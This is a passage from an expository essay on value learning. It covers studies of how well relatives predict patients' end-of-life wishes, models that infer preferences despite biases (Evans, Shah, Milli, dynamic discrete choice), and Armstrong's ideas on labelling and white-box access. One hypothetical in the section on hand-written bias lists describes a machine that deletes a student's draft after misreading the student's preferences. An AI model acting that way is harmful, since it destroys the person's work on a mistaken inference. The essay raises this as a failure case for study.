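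Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, similarly compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of a state in which they could reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no figures, the researchers applied the rule according to whether the scenario described the outlook positively or negatively. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases.

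Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that both figures are high because the scenarios they could use were easier than the rest. The surrogates and the rule were equally accurate on average, but they may have been right about different patients. If so, doctors could do better by combining the two. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that knowing the patient improves accuracy overall.

Later results are broadly similar. In studies of dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* finds a median agreement of 71 per cent, with half the results between 64 and 75 per cent. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a much lower figure of 35 per cent for agreement on the goals of care between African-American dialysis patients and their surrogates. The surrogates' confidence in their decisions was barely related to whether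 they agreed with the patients. Doctors seem to be worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes, as several studies cited by Shalowitz and colleagues found. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time, though that figure reflects poor record-keeping as well as poor judgement.

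The 2006 review found that talking with the patient beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that talking about end-of-life wishes seems only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Two small studies in the dementia review suggest that conversation can help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The second result is more encouraging for the fourth premise, because it suggests that surrogates can use good evidence when they get it, though most family conversations may not provide it.

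Surrogates also seem to project their own wishes onto the patient. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their apparent errors may have come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept. Projection works well when the surrogate resembles the patient, which would help explain why surrogates do best on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

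Surrogates sometimes give the wrong answer even when they know what the patient wants. In a study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who predicts that her father would accept a ventilator may know that he would refuse it, but be unable to say so. Consistent with this, an earlier systematic review found that surrogates were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to answer as the patient would.

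Patients' answers can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. This can't explain why surrogates were right only 68 per cent of the time, because in those studies they were predicting the answers patients gave at the time. But it makes later decisions harder to predict. If 30 per cent of answers eventually flip, whether or not the surrogate predicted them correctly, a surrogate who is right about 68 per cent of today's answers would be right about 57 per cent of the later ones. The paper also calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is roughly true of the stroke study but too strong as a general claim.

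### Predicting choices without knowing the person

Relatives often fail to predict people's wishes about dying, but much better predictions are probably possible, because these wishes seem to follow patterns that statistical models can detect. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy.

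Choices about who should receive a kidney are even easier to predict, at least for a program trained on similar choices by the same person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network trained on 20 of a respondent's choices predicted the others with 82 per cent accuracy, or 76 per cent if respondents could also remain undecided. So people can be fairly consistent even when they have to sacrifice one person's interests to another's. The language models in the study gained little or nothing from the same 20 examples.

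Language models have done better at choices between treatments. Researchers at Duke University tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. They built 50 synthetic patients from real choices about cancer care, and each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of choices correctly, which the researchers consider comparable to surrogates. But *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, points out that such results came from patients with similar preferences. The results therefore don't settle whether a model can tell patients apart.

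*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models given a particular person's earlier answers and used to predict how that person would respond. Across 19 studies, it reports an accuracy of about 75 per cent but a correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and the real people's. Twins can come close to most people's answers by giving typical ones, without predicting who will answer higher or lower than average. They were no more accurate than models given only demographic information.

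*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a related objection to plans to train a language model on an incapacitated patient's messages and other digital records. Someone can read the records directly if they contain good evidence of what the patient wanted. Otherwise, the model can at best guess from what similar people want, though its answers will sound specific to the patient.

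Predictors like these succeed only in the third of Armstrong's ways. The kidney network can predict a respondent's next decision without estimating whether the respondent would regret it.

### Whether agreement falls as the stakes rise

Toddlers reliably help an adult who has dropped a marker, while relatives misjudge a third of patients' wishes about end-of-life treatment. These results are hard to compare, because a dropped marker suggests one obvious goal, whereas researchers choose to ask about treatments because patients may disagree about them. The results are therefore weak evidence that people read simple goals well and weighty values badly.

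In the medical studies, agreement falls when the considerations are closely balanced and people resolve them differently. The importance of the decision doesn't seem to lower it. Refusing a stroke drug may be more dangerous than joining a trial, but surrogates agreed with patients 96 per cent of the time about the drug and 49 per cent about the adaptive trial. In the 1997 study of 60 pairs, agreement ranged from 17 to 97 per cent across scenarios. The earlier systematic review found that surrogates were more accurate in extreme scenarios, and GPT-4 also did better when the treatments differed more clearly.

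This gets worse when the observer and the subject come from different cultural groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some societies expect families to decide together, so what the patient alone would choose may be the wrong question. It also reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to both historical mistrust and different preferences. A man without such an order may want doctors to revive him, or he may fear that signing one would get him worse care. An observer who has never had reason to distrust a hospital may not think of the second explanation.

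How well people do therefore depends on what "random" means. People agree overwhelmingly if the comparison is with an observer who picks at random from every reward function that fits someone's behaviour. A surrogate who wrongly predicts that her husband would refuse a ventilator still assumes that he dislikes pain and cares about his family. Researchers don't ask in the questionnaires whether he wants the opposite of everything he has pursued, because they, the patients and the relatives all take for granted that he doesn't.

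Surrogates can also be compared with someone who predicts that every patient wants what most people want. They do little better than that, and in some studies no better. This still supports Armstrong's argument, because the shared assumptions only have to rule out absurd readings before ordinary evidence can settle what remains. But a machine with the same assumptions as people could serve a typical patient well and fail the one in 40 who would refuse the stroke drug. That is tolerable in an assistant that can ask, but more serious in a machine that acts for people who can no longer answer.

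### What would raise or lower confidence

The surrogate studies mostly pair each patient with one relative, so they can't show whether observers make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by asking two relatives separately about the same patient. If the relatives agreed with each other far more often than with the patient, their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right, which should lower confidence in the premise. If they made different mistakes, a machine could combine their judgements and judge the patient's wishes more accurately than either relative.

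Confidence should rise if relatives could identify patients with unusual wishes. If the surrogates in the stroke study had identified four of the five refusals instead of one, overall agreement would have barely changed, but the result would have shown that they knew something about those particular patients. A larger trial of guided conversations, like those in the 1997 study, could test whether relatives can learn to identify unusual wishes.

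A useful experiment on cultural differences would show people in many countries the same acts and ask what the actor wanted and why they acted. If observers gave Miller's contrasting explanations but named the same wants, her finding would not undermine the premise that people agree about what others want. The premise would be in doubt if observers named different wants even for simple acts, because engineers would then have to choose whose assumptions to use before the machine had learned anything.

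Relatives' accuracy in real decisions is the hardest thing to test, because what patients say about a hypothetical illness may differ from what they want when it comes. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives under stress do worse than the studies suggest. Some patients recover and can say whether the decisions made for them were what they would have wanted. Hindsight could affect their answers, but frequent objections would be stronger evidence against the premise than another study of hypothetical comas.

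## Modelling people's mistakes by hand or from data

According to Armstrong's fifth premise, engineers can give a machine the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behaviour. The most direct way is to give it a model of people's mistakes. If the model includes the fact that the man with the alarm clock gives too much weight to the near future at half past six, the machine can correct for this and infer that he wants his breakfast.

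### Why prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano (2015), a researcher in AI alignment, explained why a machine needs such a model in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, two years before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because lack of data and computing power no longer matters, and he still considers it wide open. His argument has four premises:

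1. A machine that models a person perfectly and acts on the model does what the person would do, and no better.
2. To do better, it has to discard some of the person's behaviour and keep the rest, so it needs a model of which parts are mistakes.
3. Training for accurate prediction can't supply that model, because a good prediction has to reproduce the mistakes along with everything else.
4. Writing the model down is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

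He concludes that even with unlimited data, a machine can't improve on the person until someone gives it a model of the person's mistakes, and that nobody yet knows how to provide a general model.

The first premise needs a qualification, because a copy of a person can be more useful than the person if it works faster or costs less. It could also avoid occasional slips by doing whatever the person does most often. But treating the rarer choice as the slip already assumes a model of mistakes, namely noisy rationality.

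The theorem supports the third premise, since all five readings of the woman's day predict her behaviour equally well. A model that predicts behaviour better can even be worse at inferring what people want. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli 2022), a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, proves this with a small example, restated here as nine orders in a restaurant. Three diners want to eat healthily, and two of them order salad and one soup. Six want to indulge, and two of them order soup and four cake. The first model has all these proportions right. The second is right about the healthy diners but swaps the proportions for the others, so that two thirds of them order soup and one third cake. Given what each diner wants, the first model makes the nine orders four times as likely as the second does. But if the learner has to infer those wants from the orders, and assumes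 that the two kinds of diner are equally common, the second model gives the correct list of wants a probability of about 0.15, and the first only 0.125.

The example depends on the learner being wrong about how common each kind of diner is. If the learner knew the true proportions, the accurate model would also be better at inference. But real learners often start from wrong proportions, and Milli found a similar problem in an experiment where people tried to teach a robot its goal. A model that described these teachers better did not help the robot infer the goal.

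The fourth premise is a judgement about difficulty, which depends on how much of human behaviour the model has to cover. Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which he contrasts with designing a city, running a company or setting policy. The exception has held up well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

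Outside such domains, Christiano doubts that cognitive science will fill the gap. He thinks any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer researchers want.

### Writing the mistakes down

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote two kinds of mistake into a model by hand: false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. They were concerned that anyone who assumed noisy rationality would mistake some habits for preferences. For example, a man might smoke every day but regret it and wish he could quit.

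In their formula, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the same person, choosing a month ahead, would rather wait for the $110. A Sophisticated agent foresees this change of mind and plans around it, while a Naive agent doesn't foresee it.

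The agents in the study walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The Naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The Sophisticated agent has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

Such a path can reveal a lot about what the agent wants. Suppose that k is 1, the doughnut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is five. At the start, the agent discounts the doughnuts to a quarter of their value and the café to a sixth, so it prefers the café only if the café is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnuts. One step from the shop and three from the café, the fractions are a half and a quarter, so it prefers the doughnuts unless the café is worth more than twice as much. A Naive agent that sets off for the café but gives in one step from the shop must therefore value the café between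 1.5 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts.

A machine doesn't know in advance that the agent is Naive or that k is 1, so it has to infer these too. Evans and colleagues let θ stand for a complete description of an agent: its beliefs about which places are open, the value it puts on each, whether it discounts and foresees its own discounting, its impatience k, and a number α for how reliably it picks the better option. Bayes' rule then gives

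$$P(\theta \mid \text{path}) \;\propto\; P(\text{path} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

For each possible agent, the machine calculates how likely that agent would be to take the observed path, and multiplies that by the agent's probability before the observation. If a tempted café-lover would take the path 30 per cent of the time and an erratic doughnut-lover 10 per cent, and the two started out equally likely, the café-lover ends up three times as likely as the doughnut-lover. The researchers gave every value within fixed limits the same initial probability.

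They then compared the model's explanations with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it head for the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the Naive path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the Sophisticated one. In the second, 71 participants saw one path with no background and wrote their own explanations. The model's three likeliest explanations for each path matched the participants'. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both sets of explanations. In the model, temptation fits the path only within a narrow range of values.

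The third experiment is the most relevant to value learning, because participants had to judge what the agent wanted. Fifty participants saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route on the day it chose the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants thought it did. The reported margin was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Even at the low end of that margin, nearly half rejected the rule that people want what they choose most often. A version of the model without time inconsistency would have given the same answer as that rule.

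These experiments can show only that the model's conclusions match people's judgements. The agents were invented, so nobody could check what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

The designers excluded reversed readings from this model by letting α run only from zero, for random choice, to infinity, for perfect choice. A reversed reading would need a negative α. The data determine the strength of the biases only because the designers had already decided which biases exist and that α can't be negative.

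A list of biases written by hand will also leave some out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because the student underestimated the work. A machine that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah argues that people are too complicated for any specific list to be right, so anyone who relies on one has to hope that it isn't too wrong.

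### Learning the mistakes from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn both the planner and the rewards. To avoid the impossibility theorem, they first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they had the machine favour simple planners. This excludes planners that follow a different rule on every map, but it does not exclude the reversed reading, which can follow one rule on all maps. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

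The learned planner is a neural network whose layers imitate the step-by-step calculation of an optimal plan. Given a map and a reward function, it predicts the person's moves. Training can adjust the network to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a fixed network, or adjust both at once. This gives one method for each assumption:

- If some rewards are known, the machine first trains the network on those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's moves in the other tasks.
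- If no rewards are known, the machine first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It estimates the person's rewards with this network, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit what the person does.

The researchers tested both methods on random maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Twelve simulated people supplied 8,000 demonstrations each. One was optimal, five were biased (Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), and the rest were noisy versions of those six. The score is the percentage of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The first two methods in the table use a network trained on a fixed model of the person, and the last replaces the network with an exact calculation.

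| Method | All twelve | Optimal | Naive | Noisy, no bias | Noisy and Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assumes a noisily rational person | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Exact planner for an optimal person | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

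Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either fixed model, but the gain didn't always come from learning the bias. Without known rewards, much of the advantage came from detecting whether the person was noisy. For the noisy Naive person, the method without known rewards did no better than assuming noise. The method with known rewards scored 98.5 for the same person, which suggests that it had also learned something about temptation.

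Shah and colleagues were cautious about these results because the network was an imperfect planner. The exact planner scored about ten points more than either learned planner for an optimal person, and it also did better for all five people who were biased but not noisy. The researchers concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. This is true for people without noise, but the exact planner failed badly with several of the noisy ones. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison, but they don't report one.

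Their most informative test removed the near-optimal start. With the same demonstrations and the same network, the machine's score fell from 86.4 to 2.6, but it predicted people better. On new maps it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that had started near optimal. It also predicted the Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident people more accurately. This is an experimental example of Christiano's third premise, because the version that predicted people better had learned almost nothing useful about what they wanted.

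The experiment used only simulated people, with thousands of demonstrations from each. It also relied on the strong assumption that a person has the same biases across tasks. People use rules of thumb for particular kinds of task, and someone may plan a walk well but a career badly. To get the known rewards, researchers might assume that a chess player wants to win, or ask other people what the player wants. Either way, they make a normative assumption about the easy tasks and hope that the biases they find there also apply to the hard ones.

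The work is now seven years old, and the problem has attracted less attention than one might expect. Rawat and Rust point out that people are not perfect optimisers, since a chess program can beat all of them, but they find "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people who are only boundedly rational. One exception they describe, from 2020, includes the effort of gathering information in its model and estimates both what people want and how burdensome they find that effort.

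### Asking better questions

Instead of a better model of the same choices, a designer can look for choices that reveal more. Milli does this for temptation, using a theory that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. A person first chooses a menu, for example by choosing a restaurant, and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment value c(x), which is its value to the person when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation value t(x). At the table, the person picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). Beforehand, the person values a menu A at

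$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[c(x)+t(x)] \;-\; \max_{x \in A}\,t(x)$$

The last term is a penalty for having the most tempting item within reach. It applies even if the person resists, because resisting takes effort.

The woman who eats cake every evening may be tempted by it or may just like it. In this table, skipping the cake has a value of zero in every respect.

| | Tempted by cake | Fond of cake |
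|---|---|---|
| Commitment value of cake | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Temptation value of cake | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total at the table | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of a restaurant without cake | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a restaurant that also serves cake | −0.4 | 0.2 |

She eats the cake in both cases, so observing more dinners can't show which account is right. But if she is tempted, she will choose the restaurant without cake.

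Milli proves that this holds for any number of items. Whatever a person consumes, another pair of commitment and temptation values explains it equally well while ranking the items in exactly the opposite order of commitment value. The proof reverses the commitment values and changes the temptation values to keep each total the same. (The values printed in the thesis have the wrong sign, but the argument works once they are corrected.)

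Choices between menus remove the ambiguity. To compare salad with cake, the learner asks about three menus: salad alone, cake alone, and both. If the person prefers salad alone to both, and both to cake alone, they find the cake more tempting but would choose the salad. If they value both the same as cake alone, they find the cake more tempting and would eat it. By sorting the items with such questions, the learner can work out which menus the person must value equally. Ten items make 1,023 menus, which fall into at most 55 groups of equal value. With n items, the number of questions needed to rank all the menus grows in proportion to n² log n, while an approximate ranking needs only about n log n.

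The result depends on people knowing their own weaknesses. Milli cites studies in which people restricted their own options to eat better, save more or smoke less, so some people evidently do. But a Naive diner sees no reason to avoid the restaurant with cake, and choosing it would make her look fond of cake. The method also makes the normative assumption that the preferences people have before they are tempted are the ones that count. Most people would accept this for diets, but they might hesitate to apply it to someone who plans a life of constant work and is tempted each evening to see friends.

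Uncertain situations can also reveal more about a person's preferences. If a doctor treats patients for an infection whenever its probability exceeds 20 per cent, she must regard a missed infection as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at 20 per cent the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Her decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly well would reveal nothing about this trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses such yes-or-no decisions in general and finds that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify. Under some conditions, a learner can recover them exactly even from someone who doesn't decide optimally.

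Biases can also help a learner infer what a person values, if the learner knows what the biases are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the move doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which does show their preference. But a learner who wrongly thought the optimist was cautious might conclude that the reward was worth almost any danger.

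### How economists separate wants from mistakes

Economists have worked on the same problem, inferring preferences from people's decisions over time, since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. According to Rawat and Rust, their models are mathematically almost the same as IRL models, but economists interpret the randomness differently. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work nine days in ten and a taxi on the tenth. Under noisy rationality, the taxi is probably a slip. In the economists' model, she is perfectly rational and took the taxi for a reason the observer couldn't see, such as a sore foot. The two interpretations can use the same formula and fit the same data, but a machine would stop her from calling taxis if it accepted the first and leave her alone if it accepted the second.

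The economists' models need strong assumptions to produce a unique answer. With ten situations and three actions in each, a complete record of behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers. The unknowns are 30 rewards, 270 probabilities for what the person expects each action to lead to, and a discount factor. Economists usually remove the 270 unknown probabilities by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They often treat the discount factor as known, and they fix one reward in each situation, as in the study of bus engines. That leaves 20 unknown rewards, which the 20 numbers can determine.

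Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate rules out mistakes caused by false beliefs. Researchers can instead assume that they know what people want, and infer people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. This let them estimate what the servers believed about where to aim, and they attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. This is the same strategy as learning a planner from tasks with known rewards, applied to real people.

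Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin defended this strategy in general terms in 2007. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and someone chooses a bet that pays $90 on tails over one that pays $100 on heads. If they want money and don't care which way the coin lands, the choice reveals a false belief about the coin. If we don't assume they're indifferent to how it lands, the choice might show only that they like tails.

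In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without first deciding what they truly want. Under their approach, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This works when choices are consistent, but the man with the alarm clock may choose in the evening to get up early and then choose in the morning to sleep longer, in which case neither option counts as better. An economist can exclude the morning choices if the man was too drowsy to understand them, but showing this takes evidence about his state of mind as well as his choices.

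The timing of choices doesn't necessarily reveal impatience either. In 2021 Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack analysed people who have to finish a task by a deadline when the burden of doing it varies randomly from day to day. If people become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, an observer can explain this with any degree of impatience, including none, by choosing a suitable distribution of daily burdens. This holds whether people fully foresee their impatience or don't foresee it at all. So to measure how much a student procrastinates, the observer needs some independent knowledge of how burdensome the work is.

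### How much structure each method needs

| Method | What the designers must supply | What the data can then determine |
|---|---|---|
| Model written by hand (Evans and colleagues) | the form of each bias, and that people tend towards what they value | how strong the biases are, and the likelier beliefs and wants |
| Learned planner, no known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | that the person plans alike in similar tasks and is close to optimal | approximate rewards, and how far the person departs from optimal |
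| Learned planner, some known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | that the person plans alike in similar tasks, and what they want in some of them | the biases, and approximate rewards in the other tasks |
| Choices between menus (Milli) | the theory of temptation, and that people foresee it and choose menus well | the complete ranking of menus |
| Dynamic discrete choice (Rawat and Rust) | that people are rational and have accurate beliefs, the discount factor, and one reward in each situation | all the other rewards |

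Each method relies on designers trusting at least one kind of choice, whether most choices, those in familiar tasks or those made in advance. That assumption can be simple. In the gridworld experiment, the network recovered most of the useful information about rewards when it started near optimal, and almost none otherwise. The researchers could start it this way without knowing which biases the person had. So Christiano's fourth premise is too pessimistic for tasks like these, because a machine can learn some of the mistakes once its designers have specified roughly what success looks like.

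For larger tasks the premise remains plausible. A traveller makes thousands of journeys, and researchers can assume that most go roughly where the traveller wants. But someone may plan a city only once, over decades, and nobody, including the planner, may know which decisions were mistakes. Researchers would then have no large set of trusted choices from which a machine could learn to recognise mistakes.

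## Taking the assumptions from human judgements or from inside the agent

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes his own version of the fifth premise, which relies on extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret one another. It needs neither a list of biases nor a large set of trusted choices. He would rather extract these assumptions than any one person's values because a machine that has learned how people infer what others want can work out what anyone wants, without starting again for each person. Designers could look for the assumptions in the judgements people make or in the inner workings of the mind that makes them.

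### Labelling examples

Armstrong illustrates the use of human judgements with a company, such as Facebook, that wants less clickbait in its feeds. He defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The company can record clicks, but by the 2018 theorem it can't deduce people's preferences, such as what they ultimately want to see, from that record alone.

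The programmers choose some examples of clickbait and look at how readers engage with them. They train a neural network to find other posts with the same kind of engagement, which gives them many candidates. They label the clear cases of clickbait and non-clickbait, retrain the network, and repeat this a few times. Then they let it run, audit its decisions occasionally, and look inside it for features it shouldn't be using, as when a network recognises dumbbells partly by the arms holding them.

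Armstrong thinks this could well work. But at every stage the programmers rely on their own view of what readers really want:

| Stage | What the programmers have to judge |
|---|---|
| Choosing the first examples | which popular posts readers would rather not have seen |
| Labelling the candidates | the same, for posts the network has found |
| Tuning | when the results look good enough to stop |
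| Auditing | which of the network's decisions are mistakes |
| Looking inside | which features belong to clickbait and which are accidents |

According to *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, programmers who correct an error in a value-learning system are often injecting their own preferences into it, even when the correction feels like ordinary debugging, as it can with the last three. Suppose the network flags a slideshow of kittens, and a programmer who likes kittens marks this as a false alarm. The correction improves the network only if the readers were also glad to see the kittens.

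Programmers make similar choices when they build a network to recognise dogs, but they are approximating a somewhat objective definition of a dog. Clickbait has no such definition, because what counts as clickbait depends on the preferences of whoever sees the post.

Armstrong still considers it largely valid for programmers to use their own assumptions. Programmers and readers are all human, so a programmer's guess about what readers would regret is usually close to what the readers would say. He adds that this may be the only option until someone solves the general problem. The argument relies mainly on the fourth premise, so that premise's limits apply here too. Relatives predicted patients' wishes about as well as a rule that used no information about the individual patient. For a news feed, knowing what the typical reader wants may be enough, since wrongly hiding a post does little harm.

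The method fails where programmers and readers disagree, and the programmers' own tests won't reveal it. Suppose the two groups would agree about 900 posts out of 1,000, and the network learns to reproduce the programmers' labels perfectly. The programmers also labelled the test set, so the network scores perfectly on it and their audits find no errors. By the readers' standards, it is wrong about 100 posts, and more labels from the same programmers can't lower that number. If most of the 100 are football gossip and none of the programmers follows football, football fans lose much of what they came to read. Armstrong advises programmers to look out for such differences, which is easier if they realise they are making assumptions.

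He also expects trouble when the content changes. He thinks people judge what someone wants using a collection of makeshift methods that evolved over time, so their labels don't follow one natural category that a network could extend to new cases. Each new kind of post may therefore need new labels.

The labels help only because the designers tell the machine to treat them as true. A machine that merely watched programmers sort posts would learn more about their behaviour, and the theorem would apply to that behaviour too.

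**Asking the readers.** The company could also collect judgements from the readers. In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, but many of their biases differ. For example, people discount the future more steeply when they act than when they say what they want. If a reader opens 40 slideshows in a week but on Sunday approves of only five, the difference may be evidence of bias.

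Martin expects designers would still need some labels, though perhaps far fewer. He proposes first checking whether machines that learn from actions end up with different policies from those that learn from approval. Even if they do, someone has to decide which source to trust, since a reader may approve of long articles about tax policy only to seem serious. In the discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he gives a more extreme case where someone with a gun forces a person to report being as happy as possible. A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that the person likes being threatened.

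### Three levels of access

A commenter under the December post asked what data could teach a machine to recognise mistakes, since any data about a person would probably be part of that person's policy, and the theorem holds even when the machine knows the whole policy. Armstrong answered that a machine could also use the internal structure of the person's algorithm, which is not part of the policy.

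He later distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any environment and record what it does, which is enough to learn its policy. With white-box access, the observer can also see the algorithm. One reader compared this to stepping through a robot's source code with every name replaced by a random string. The observer can see that one module calls another, but not what either is for. Structured white-box access adds the names, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

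People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. When a speaker freezes on stage, the audience sees only the behaviour, but they use their theory of mind to infer that the speaker is probably afraid.

Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the hard part is inferring a higher level from a lower one. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing. Engineers who reconstruct a system from its inputs and outputs usually choose whichever model serves their purpose, and Armstrong accepts that simplicity is a very effective guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour. Simplicity stops being an effective guide when the observer has the algorithm and needs to name its parts.

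### Two programs for Alice

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* returns to the poker game to show what looking inside can achieve. The post writes Alice as a short program that first calculates

$$P = a\,h_1(\text{cards}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour})$$

Here h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's hand is random, h₂ is her chance judging by how he behaves, and a is the weight she gives to the cards. She calls if P > 0.5 and otherwise folds. In another version of the program, she calls if P < 0.5. Suppose that in this hand h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2:

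| | Trusts the cards (a = 1) | Trusts Bob's behaviour (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if P > 0.5 | call | fold |
| Calls if P < 0.5 | fold | call |

Two of the four programs fold, but only one of those two seems to have winning as its goal. Someone who can read the code can tell them apart just by checking the direction of the inequality sign.

These two programs would act differently in some other hands, for example if Alice had strong cards and Bob looked nervous. The theorem concerns agents that always act the same, but a small change to the example produces such a pair. Suppose we start with the program that calls if P > 0.5, replace h₁ and h₂ with 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₂, and reverse the inequality. The new program calculates 1 − P and calls if the result is below 0.5. This happens exactly when P is above 0.5, so the new program makes the same choice as the original in every hand.

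If the new heuristics still stand for Alice's chance of winning, this program describes the third Alice, who wants to lose but always acts as if she wants to win because she gets every estimate backwards. If they stand for her chance of losing, the program is only a roundabout way to write the Alice who wants to win. Theorem 1 starts from a policy, and both programs have the same policy, so it can't distinguish between them. A method that reads the programs can, so in this sense the theorem as Armstrong and Mindermann state it doesn't cover white-box access. But the observer still has to find out what the heuristics stand for.

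Armstrong has the same worry about h₂. We can see from the program only that a number falls when Bob looks confident. (The post at one point has the number rise instead, but the argument works only if it falls.) Perhaps Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, so a low number means he has a poor hand. If she then folds, she is trying to lose.

More detail about the program would help. h₂ would look much more like an estimate of her chance of winning if it learned from experience and moved in the right direction whenever Bob showed his cards, or if it also rose when her own cards were better. Armstrong thinks that, in general, only a few interpretations make sense when an agent has a rich enough internal structure and deals well with the real world.

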